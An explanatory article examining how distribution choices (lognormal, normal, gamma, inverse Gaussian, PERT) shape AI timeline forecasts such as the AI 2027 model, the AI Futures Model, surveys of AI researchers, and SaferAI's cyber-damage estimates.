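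How far ahead people forecast also matters. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, finds that professional economic forecasters judge their own uncertainty better for the coming year than for later ones. Many AI forecasts extend much further ahead. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a more encouraging case, a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts in which only one 90% interval had failed, the one for beating people at the video game Angry Birds. But an interval that hasn't ended can't yet be shown to be too early, and the article later questions the experts' foresight in light of a second survey.

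A modeller who multiplied every expert's σ by 2.44 would therefore make the well-calibrated experts' intervals far too wide. If an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, the widened intervals would miss it less than once in 16,000 questions, and the modeller would estimate a 9% chance of a billion-dollar loss when the expert's own figure of 0.05% was right.

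## How much did the lognormal matter in the AI 2027 timelines model and its successors?

The lognormal mattered a lot in one part of the model and little in another. In the April 2025 forecast, six stages of AI development have a combined median of about 30 months if each is lognormal, and 78 months if each is normal with the same 80% interval. But giving a much heavier tail to the input with the widest range, from 1 month to 1,200 years, would not change the forecast much. Some assumptions unrelated to the distribution family, such as how quickly research gets harder, also moved the median date by a year or more.

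### The two methods

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the forecast to support *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Both their methods estimate when a leading company will have a superhuman coder.

The time-horizon method starts from an AI system that completes 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Each simulation draws the time horizon a superhuman coder needs and the horizon's doubling time, then calculates how long the doublings take. It adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than those they have released.

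The benchmarks-and-gaps method, which Lifland trusts more, first draws a date when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that level and a superhuman coder. It draws six of these times from lognormal distributions and gets the seventh, for the time-horizon gap, from a small separate simulation.

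In both methods, AI's growing contribution to research then shortens the total.

A lognormal's median is the geometric mean of the interval's ends, so a forecaster who gives only the ends also sets the median, possibly without thinking about it.

### A target of 1,200 years

The upper end of Lifland's 80% interval for the required time horizon is 1,200 years. He acknowledges that this sounds high, but thinks the difference between METR's test tasks and real work may be very large. Only the number of doublings enters the calculation, so the interval distorts the forecast less than it seems to.

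The code in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* (Jurkovic and Lifland) counts work time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland's median target of 10 years is 80,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, which takes about 16 doublings to reach. The table shows how long it takes to reach different targets if the first doubling takes 4.7 months, the median under the lognormal. It leaves out AI's contribution to research and the smaller adjustments.

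| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a steady rate | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 44 | 30 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 77 | 39 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 110 | 43 |
| 1 million years | 32.9 | 156 | 46 |

Fitting a normal distribution instead of a lognormal to Lifland's interval would raise the median target horizon from 10 years to 600. Reaching that target would take 28 months longer if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, or 4 months longer if the doublings get faster. About 10% of draws from the normal would also be negative horizons, which have no logarithm.

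Using a distribution with a heavier tail matters even less. Lifland wrote that he would ideally like a fatter right tail than a lognormal has for a related question, the horizon needed on real work. Fitting a log-logistic to the 1-month to 1,200-year interval would raise the target's 99th percentile from 59,000 years to about 223,000. The difference is 1.9 doublings, or nine months at a steady doubling rate.

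The last column of the table describes faster-than-exponential growth, which Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.7 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 47 months, whatever the target. Over the 80% interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, that limit ranges from 25 to 90 months. The results of these simulations therefore depend far more on the doubling time than on the target.

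One reader showed how strong this effect is by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, which would take 14 years at a steady rate. The median date moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still around 2026.

### Adding up six gaps

Gaps enter the benchmarks-and-gaps method as months, without a logarithm, so the choice of family has much more influence there. These are Lifland's six lognormal gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

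| Gap | 80% interval | Lognormal median | Lognormal mean | Normal median and mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling complex codebases | 0.5 to 18 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Working without outside feedback | 0.8 to 45 | 6.0 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Handling several projects | 0.5 to 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Specialised skills | 0.5 to 6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Cost and speed | 1 to 48 | 6.9 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Other gaps | 1 to 30 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
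| Sum | | about 25 | about 68 | about 78 |

The sums of the means are fairly close, at 68 and 78 months, but the sums of the medians differ by a factor of three. The timelines forecast reports a median, so it depends heavily on these medians, which change the most with the choice of distribution family.

The median of the total also depends on whether long gaps tend to occur together. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that they do, because if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. The code draws normal variables with a correlation of 0.7, converts each to a percentile, and uses the gap length at that percentile. With that correlation, the six lognormal gaps have a combined median of roughly 30 months. Correlation doesn't change the mean, which stays at 68 months, or the median under normal distributions, which stays at 78.

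If the gaps were perfectly correlated, they would all fall at the same percentile in each simulation. The total would then have the same 80% interval under both families, 4.3 to 151 months, because both match the forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles. The medians would still differ, at 25 months for the lognormal and 78 for the other family.

Making the tail heavier without changing the scale has the opposite effect. Log-logistic fits to the six intervals have the same medians as the lognormals, but their means add up to 159 months. That would be a serious problem for an estimate of expected delay but should make little difference to the median date.

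These totals leave out AI's contribution to research. The write-up gives an example in which AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Under the simulation's formula, the calendar time in that example is a little over half the total, so the 48-month gap between the lognormal and normal medians would shrink to about 25 months. That is still a large difference for a forecast with a median of December 2028.

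The choice of distribution also affects the most likely year. A lognormal peaks before its median, and long before it when the interval is wide. Lifland's estimate for the cost-and-speed gap has a median of 6.9 months and a mean of 21.7 months, but its most likely value is about three weeks. When many of the inputs have this shape, the forecast tends to peak early and trail off slowly. Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps forecast had 2027 as its most likely year but a median in late 2028. After his May 2025 update, 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely and the median was March 2030.

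Lifland and Jurkovic defend setting the story in 2027 partly by noting that it is one of the most likely years in every version of the model. This claim depends more on the choice of a skewed distribution than the median does. The lognormal isn't the only cause of the early peak, since accelerating doublings also produce one.

### Did the forecasters think in multiples?

A normal distribution is a poor alternative for the gaps between milestones. Each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, so a gap can't be negative, but a normal fit to the interval from 0.5 to 18 months puts 9% of its probability below zero. Checking whether the forecasters' own medians were close to the geometric means of their intervals' endpoints would be more useful than comparing the lognormal with a normal.

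For the codebase gap, Lifland first settled on a median of 3 months, then applied "a factor of 6 on each side" to get bounds of 0.5 and 18 months. He was reasoning in multiples, which a lognormal represents well.

The feedback gap is a less clear case. Lifland multiplied three ranges: 1 to 18 months for losing one kind of feedback, a factor of 2 to 10 for tasks that are much harder to evaluate, and 10% to 50% for the part that earlier progress would leave undone. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini for the result, and it gave roughly 0.8 to 45 months. If all three ranges are 80% intervals of independent lognormals, the product has an 80% interval of about 0.7 to 27 months. Using that interval would lower the gap's median from 6.0 to 4.2 months and its mean from 20.7 to about 12. Multiplying uncertain factors is a good reason to use a lognormal, but here the way the ranges were combined affected the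 mean more than switching the final interval from a lognormal to a normal would have.

For the cost-and-speed gap, Lifland focused mainly on the ends of the range. He started with 0.35 to 1.5 years and adjusted it several times, finally widening it "for good measure" to 0.1 to 4 years. That reasoning gives no basis for choosing 6.9 months as the middle. He later found a mistake in the calculation, and correcting it would have given 0.7 years on one set of data and 1.9 years on another.

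The forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, provide a better check, because their medians in the results table don't follow the geometric-mean rule. They combine two people's forecasts, and the combined forecast need not be lognormal even if each person's was.

| Gap | FutureSearch 80% interval | Geometric mean | Reported median | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling complex codebases | 2.4 to 33.9 | 9.0 | 11 | 18.2 |
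| Working without outside feedback | 1.7 to 58 | 9.9 | 18.3 | 29.9 |
| Handling several projects | 0.7 to 5.3 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Specialised skills | 0.5 to 4.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Cost and speed | 4.5 to 36 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| Other gaps | 2 to 58.8 | 10.8 | 14.7 | 30.4 |
| Sum | | 46 | 62 | 104 |

All six reported medians lie between the medians of the lognormal and the normal fitted to the same interval, and five are closer to the lognormal's. Fitting lognormals to only the ends of the intervals would lower the sum of the medians from 62 months to 46. That error is much smaller than the one the normal would produce, but it is still 16 months at the 2024 pace, or perhaps 8 to 10 months of calendar time. Asking for a median along with the interval, and using it, would avoid the error.

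### Where the clock starts

The benchmarks-and-gaps method also uses a lognormal for a calendar date. Lifland's 80% interval for matching the best humans on RE-Bench runs from September 2025 to January 2031. A lognormal needs a zero point, so someone has to choose a date from which to count, and this choice changes the median:

| What the lognormal describes | Median date |
|---|---|
| Months since April 2025 | October 2026 |
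| Months since January 2025 | January 2027 |
| Months since January 2020 | November 2027 |
| The calendar year itself | May 2028 |

Counted from April 2025, the interval runs from 5 to 69 months, so the upper end is almost 14 times the lower. An earlier start brings that ratio closer to 1 and makes the lognormal more like a normal, whose median is also May 2028. In one outside analysis of the model, Lifland's median wait is about 1.8 years, which is consistent with a start in early 2025.

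Starting the lognormal close to the date of the forecast makes sense, because the forecaster is uncertain about how much longer something will take. But the median changes if someone reruns the model with a later start and keeps the same two dates. Jurkovic's interval, from August 2025 to November 2026, is much narrower, so the median can move less. A lognormal counted from April 2025 has its median in late December 2025, less than three months before the normal's.

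Lifland and Jurkovic did adjust the zero point for another input, the factor by which a superhuman coder speeds up algorithmic progress. Lifland's 80% interval for this factor is 2.5 to 40. Because a factor of 1 means no speed-up, they subtracted 1 from each end before fitting the lognormal and added it back afterwards. This gives a median of about 8.6, whereas a lognormal fitted directly to 2.5 and 40 would have a median of 10.

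### The inverse Gaussian dispute

Peter Johnson, whose comments led to the May 2025 update, argued that the lognormal greatly exaggerates the chance of extremely short doubling times. He proposed an inverse Gaussian distribution instead.

An inverse Gaussian describes how long a quantity that drifts steadily upwards, with random fluctuations, takes to first reach a given level, so it is a natural candidate for a doubling time. It has two parameters, a mean and a shape. For a given mean, a smaller shape parameter makes the distribution wider. Its probability density falls off faster than the lognormal's as the time approaches zero.

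Lifland replied that he had compared the lognormal and inverse Gaussian curves for the doubling time of 2.5 to 9 months and that they looked very similar. The two distributions are very similar here. An inverse Gaussian with the lognormal's mean (5.37 months) and variance has a shape parameter of 18.9, and its median is within about 1% of the lognormal's 4.74 months.

Johnson then narrowed his objection to the doubling time that applies after AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench. The 80% interval for this doubling time is much wider, from 0.5 to 18 months, because Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for changes in the trend and a different mix of tasks. The matching inverse Gaussian has a mean of 7.97 months and a shape of 1.315. Johnson found that its 10th and 90th percentiles, 0.44 and 18.7 months, still barely differ from the lognormal's.

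| Doubling time with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of under 0.1 months | 0.75% | 0.03% |
| Chance of under 0.25 months | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Chance of under 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| Median | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| Mean | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |

Johnson is right about the extremes, since the lognormal makes a doubling time of under three days 22 times as likely as the inverse Gaussian does. But the two curves give the same probability of a doubling time below about 11 days, and for cutoffs somewhat above that, the inverse Gaussian gives the higher probability. The inverse Gaussian also has the shorter median, so using it would probably bring the forecast forward slightly. The median horizon at the RE-Bench milestone is about five doublings short of the median horizon the method requires next. At a steady rate, those doublings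 would take about 11 months instead of 15. Fitting the inverse Gaussian to the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the mean and variance gives much the same result, with a median of about 2.3 months.

Johnson's stronger argument is about the width of the interval. He argues that for a plausible doubling process, the mean divided by the shape should be far below 2.9, but here it is about 6. Moving from the narrower interval to the wider one lowers the median doubling time from 4.7 months to 3.0 and the 10th percentile to a fifth of its previous value, but raises the mean from 5.4 months to 8.0. In his view, early arrival dates then come from the forecasters' uncertainty, not from any estimate that progress will speed up. If a doubling time of half a month is implausible, the lower end of the interval should change, because any distribution family that matches it will give a 10% chance to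 doubling times that short.

### Choices that moved the forecast more

The May 2025 update shows how much other modelling choices mattered. Lifland made seven changes, none of which replaced a lognormal with another family:

| Change | Time-horizon median | Benchmarks-and-gaps median |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Accelerating growth becomes likelier at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
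| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of the research workforce | no change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of computing power | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast the doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |

Together, the changes moved the two medians by 18 and 15 months. Two of the changes each replaced a fixed number in the April model with a distribution, and neither moved the medians by more than three months. The largest change by far was to the model's structure, specifically how much more effort each further research step takes.

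A coding error had an effect of similar size. The model was supposed to exponentially increase only the speedup that AI adds, which is 0.1 if AI already makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast, but the code exponentially increased the whole multiplier of 1.1. With the write-up's example values of 1.1 and 8.5, the multiplier halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 but was 3.06. As a result, a given amount of progress took about 52% of the time it would have taken at the 2024 pace, instead of about 65%. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error made their median about 9 months too early.

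The pseudonymous physicist titotal wrote the most detailed critique of the model, working mostly with its median inputs and largely setting the lognormals aside. He mainly objected to the model's accelerating growth. He argued that little evidence supported the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time, and the April model treated the 10% as certain. He fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. No change of distribution family in the model changes the forecast by nearly as much.

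Lifland and his *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's corrections and paid him $500. They still considered accelerating growth plausible, and replied that even without it, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was more than 10% in their updated model. They also argued that a forecast has to include important factors even when there is little data on them. That is reasonable, but it means the fitted intervals are only as reliable as the judgement behind the model's structure.

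Switching the six gaps from lognormal to normal would have moved the forecast by about two years, a very large change compared with these choices, while switching to a more plausible family would have moved it only a little. The lognormal affected the forecast mostly by placing each gap's median at the geometric mean of its interval's endpoints. The forecasters' own reasoning supports that placement better for some gaps than for others.

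### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model. It still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but uses them to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) a fully automated coder would need. It then simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI systems together increase effective compute.

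With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon method to December 2031 in the new model. The organisation divides the five years as follows:

| Reason | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before full automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
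| New estimates for various inputs | 1 year |

This comparison sets every input to its median, so the tails of the distributions don't affect it. The choice of distribution family could have affected it only by determining some of those medians.

Accelerating growth still matters a great deal. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model predicts full automation of coding in 2029. If the time horizon instead grows at a steady exponential rate, the date moves to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it had recently. The developers' sensitivity analysis found that some inputs matter much more than others, and the model's website has sliders for the five most influential. The sliders change the value of an input but don't test the shape of its distribution.

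Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence still won't exist in 2050.

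A lognormal would fit Lifland's adjusted forecast poorly. Counted from the end of 2025, his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away. A lognormal through the 10th and 90th percentiles would have a median of 9.4 years, three years later than his. A lognormal through the 10th and 50th would put the 90th percentile in 2054, while he put it in 2085. Anyone who reuses this forecast should take all three percentiles, because a lognormal built from any two of them gets the third badly wrong.

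### The 2026 update

The next major revision reduced the model's dependence on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. It adds two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each author weights the three methods, and the model mixes the resulting forecasts.

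Coding uplift gets the most weight. In a simplified version, the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until it reaches the level of full automation. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A required uplift of 32, which the full model implies, adds about three and a half months. The uncertain target therefore matters much less than it did with time horizons, where the ends of Lifland's interval were almost 14 doublings apart.

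The lower tail of the present uplift is now more important. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that found a speed-up of 4% to 20%. The model works with the uplift minus 1, so if the true uplift were 1.04 instead of 2, the starting value would be 0.04 instead of 1, and full automation would take 23 months longer. A modeller who fitted a distribution to the uplift itself might miss this factor of 25, because 1.04 and 2 look fairly close. Subtracting 1 before fitting, as Lifland and Jurkovic did for their research multiplier, at least puts the uncertainty on the right scale.

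This version's forecasts are still adjusted by hand. One author thought the model was too confident, and lowered the probability that coding is fully automated by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second change nearly doubles the probability that coding is not fully automated by 2035.

The same author also changed the forecast for the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, each simulation caps the length of this step at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. The cap alone halves the chance of the step taking more than five years and cuts the chance of more than ten years by three quarters. Very few changes of distribution family would affect the upper tail that much. Readers can easily see and dispute the cap, which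 is usually not true of the tail of a fitted curve.

### Models based on computing power

Two other well-known forecasts start from the computing power needed to train an advanced AI system. One of them, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, estimates it from scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to how well a model predicts text. Some of its inputs are normal and others lognormal. A normal fitted to a number of orders of magnitude is already a lognormal for the underlying quantity, so this mix is less arbitrary than it sounds. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* notes that changing the inputs moves the median date significantly, and that the method assumes scaling laws hold far outside the range in which researchers have measured them. Epoch AI also found inconsistencies in one widely used scaling law, and correcting them makes the forecast date earlier.

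Tom Davidson's takeoff model uses the human brain as a guide to the computing power required. It then estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of research tasks to automating all of them. With Davidson's original inputs, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

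## Does the family matter in surveys of AI researchers?

The distribution family hardly affects the main dates from the best-known survey of AI researchers, although it badly distorts some individual answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) refitted the 2023 round with several other families, and the combined forecast barely moved. By contrast, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median date by more than 60 years. The family probably matters more at the far end of the forecast, where the chance of automating every occupation reaches 80% only in 2843.

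### Three answers and one gamma curve

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI goes to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two questions about human-level AI: when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation.

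Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say in how many years the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 for occupations. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs and then average the fitted probabilities for every year. The average reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

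Half of the respondents answered in years and the other half in probabilities, and the fitted curves make it possible to combine their answers. But the respondents only entered numbers and never saw the curves.

A gamma distribution describes a positive quantity, is skewed to the right and has a tail that falls roughly exponentially. Its two parameters are scale and shape. Changing the scale multiplies every quantile by the same factor, so the shape alone determines the ratios between quantiles. Fitting the curve to a respondent's 10% and 50% years therefore also fixes the 90% year.

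A gamma distribution fitted to the first two answers sometimes comes close to the third. The median answers for tasks were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma through the first two reaches 90% after about 53 years. But if a respondent gives 10, 20 and 150 years, expecting success soon while allowing for a long delay, the gamma through the first two reaches 90% after only 35 years. No other gamma can match all three answers either, so which ones the fitted curve misses depends on the fitting routine.

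### How the fits go wrong

Like SHELF's software, the routine minimises squared errors in the probabilities. Adamczewski found that when the gamma fits badly, this method tends to match two points closely and miss the third. In the poor fits he examined, the worst-fitting point was always the 10% or the 90% one.

In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave just over 99.98%. This raised the odds from 9:1 to about 7,000:1, a factor of 777. In another case, the fitted odds at the 10% point were off by a factor of 13. The typical fit was acceptable, but Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% were extremely poor.

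Squared error allows this because it treats a given number of percentage points the same everywhere. Raising 90% to 99.98% costs about as much as raising 50% to 60%, and overshooting a stated 90% can never cost more than that, because no probability exceeds 100%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

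Compared with a perfect fit, moving from 90% to 99.98% adds more than 25 times as much log loss as moving from 50% to 60%, and the added loss grows without limit as q approaches 1. With log loss, the outer points now influenced the gamma fit, though the curve still couldn't pass through all three points.

Adamczewski then tried other families, including the Weibull and the generalised gamma, with both loss functions. Even the generalised gamma, which has three parameters, couldn't match every set of three points in his tests. He therefore also used smooth curves of his own design that pass exactly through the stated points, as the metalog does.

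The method behind these exact-fit curves is proprietary. Adamczewski has published the fitted curves and the rest of the code, so anyone can inspect each curve and repeat the averaging, but outsiders can't check the rule that shapes the curves beyond the last stated point. His main finding is that the exact-fit curves, the other families and the loss function all had no dramatic effect on the combined forecast. This is easier to believe because the exact-fit curves come from a paid service that uses methods he developed, and a large effect could have helped promote it.

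### Why the average hides the errors

Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Much of the reason is probably that an error changes the average according to its size in percentage points, and an error of a factor of 777 in the odds is an error of only 10 points in the probability. If 15% of respondents had errors that large, all in the same direction and the same year, the average would rise by 1.5 points. The combined forecast for tasks climbs from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, or almost 2 points a year, so a 1.5-point rise would move a date in that period by less than a year. The actual shift should be smaller, because real errors affect different years and some of them cancel out.

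The errors are also small compared with the disagreement among respondents. When Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

Bad fits would show up much more if the curves were combined using the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters recommend and which is more sensitive to extreme predictions. If one expert says 10% and another 1%, the result is about 3.2%, and if the second says 0.1% instead, it falls to 1.0%. The ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. With the geometric mean, the same 15% of bad fits would multiply the combined odds by 2.7, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%.

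Adamczewski couldn't use this method for the survey because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, which forces the combined result to 0% or 100% too. When he limited how extreme any prediction could be, he found that the ordinary average behaves roughly like a geometric mean that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. The gamma's worst errors are below 10% and above 90%, so the stable average is not evidence that the gamma describes individual researchers well. A modeller who wants to use one respondent's curve should go back to that person's three answers.

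### Choices that moved the dates

Adamczewski compares his preferred analysis with the original method:

| Question | Curves | How combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Exact fit | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 63-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to justify, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. They point out that only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had also just considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs machines would take over. That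 may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases.

Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Of the first 20 articles that Adamczewski found citing the survey, seven reported a date for either question, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are given probabilities and asked for years, or given years and asked for probabilities. For tasks, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines these two forecasts, of about 2040 and about 2057. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in a separate 2019 survey, where fixed probabilities made the forecasts 57% shorter.

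Choosing between the mean and the median matters most away from the middle of the forecast. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by some early year at 0%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. For a much later year, they might say 10%, 60%, 97%, 99% and 100%, which gives a mean of 73% and a median of 97%. The median therefore produces a steeper curve and a more confident forecast. In the real data on occupations, the respondents' curves for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The mean falls between the clusters, and the median depends on which cluster is larger.

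Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He rates the median's effect on the numbers as high but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He rates the effect of the exact-fit curves as minimal and has high confidence that they are an improvement.

Other research doesn't settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the respondents' gamma parameters, citing evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate. Cooke (2023), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, used 49 expert studies to test a different method, averaging the experts' quantiles, and found that it produced narrower, less statistically accurate distributions. Neither result directly tests the median probability, but Cooke's is a reason to be wary of methods that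 make a panel look more certain. A mean is also simple to interpret as the chance one would get by picking a respondent at random and adopting that person's forecast.

Zhang and colleagues' method gives the family more influence because the combined curve is itself a gamma. They compared this curve with the mean of the fitted curves and with a smoothing technique that assumes no family. The 50% date stayed close to 2060, but their curve was steeper than both alternatives. They attribute the steepness partly to the gamma, which always reaches 100% eventually, even for a respondent who thinks human-level AI may never arrive. They advise readers to keep this in mind when interpreting the distant tail.

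### The year 2843

Small errors in probability produce large errors in dates where the combined curve is nearly flat. For occupations, the curve rises from 50% in 2110 to 80% in 2843, or 30 points in 733 years. A change of 1.5 points moves a date in this stretch by 37 years on average, but moves the early part of the task forecast by less than a year. Changing the distribution family can therefore shift the 80% date by decades while barely changing the curve.

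Many respondents also said nothing about years so far away. Among those who started from fixed years, the median answers for occupations were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Three familiar families that match the last two answers extend them very differently:

| Family | Years until 50% | Years until 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 142 | 227 |
| Gamma | 159 | 285 |
| Lognormal | 229 | 621 |

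The Weibull and gamma distributions are fairly similar, so swapping one for the other is a weak test of whether the family matters. The lognormal puts the 80% date more than twice as far away as the gamma does.

At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave a 0% chance of full automation within 50 years. A gamma curve can match three zeros arbitrarily closely if it rises late enough, so these answers don't show whether it should rise in 2150 or in 5000. If the analysis includes these respondents, their dates for full automation effectively come from the fitting routine. They matter most at the 80% point, because by then most other respondents' curves are close to 100% and the average can rise only as the sceptics' curves do.

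Some respondents also gave enormous numbers. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000. The year 2843 shows that a sizeable minority expects full automation to take a very long time or never happen, but it is too sensitive to be useful as a date.

### Newer surveys

Katja Grace ran a fourth round of the survey in 2024. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but AI Impacts, the project behind the survey, had no post with them on its blog as of May 2026. The 2023 figures are therefore old for such a fast-moving field, but they still show how the method works.

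The Forecasting Research Institute also fits curves for some purposes in a newer panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Experts usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. To pool these answers, the researchers fit a beta distribution if the quantity has limits on both sides and a gamma distribution if it has only one, then take a weighted average of the curves. They minimise errors in the quantity itself, so a five-year miss counts the same at every percentile. The error that turned 90% into 99.98% therefore can't arise in the same way. But half of each expert's probability lies outside the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the researchers warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

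The panel's published dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) do not require a fitted curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts for the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for quartiles of the year, assuming that this happens. The median answers were 80% for the chance and 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the quartiles.

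Asking in two steps lets an expert express doubt that the event will happen this century, which a gamma distribution fitted to dates can't represent properly. Multiplying the median answers gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% between those years. The two-step format makes it easy to misread 2050 as the 50% date. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people. The overall chance doesn't reach 90% before 2100, and the experts' answers give no basis for choosing a later date.

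The wording of questions remains a problem for the new panel. For some questions, respondents must predict what share of the panel will later hold a certain view, so that the researchers can score the answers. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread a long and complicated question of this kind, and recommends asking directly for the probability of each level of AI progress. The panel's organisers corrected their report's description of the question but maintained that the main findings stand. If respondents did misread the question, no choice of distribution would correct the result.

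## What does a bounded distribution do to estimates of AI-enabled cyber damage?

A bounded distribution rules out the most extreme losses, but it can give a higher mean loss than an unbounded one. SaferAI, a research organisation that models AI-enabled cyberattacks, uses a bounded PERT distribution for damage. Suppose the expert on computer crime adds a best guess of $10 million to the 90% interval of $1 million to $100 million. SaferAI's fitting method then gives a mean loss of $40 million, compared with $27 million for the lognormal. The largest loss possible under the PERT is about $201 million, while the lognormal leaves a 1.6% chance of a loss above $200 million.

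### Nine scenarios and four factors

Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios for SaferAI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each, they multiply the four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage per success) to get the expected damage per year. They do this for attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers whose AI can solve every task in two security benchmarks.

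The nine human experts covered only ransomware against small firms, which required 50 estimates from each. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The October 2025 level of AI is already well out of date. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and some newer models have improved faster than that trend.

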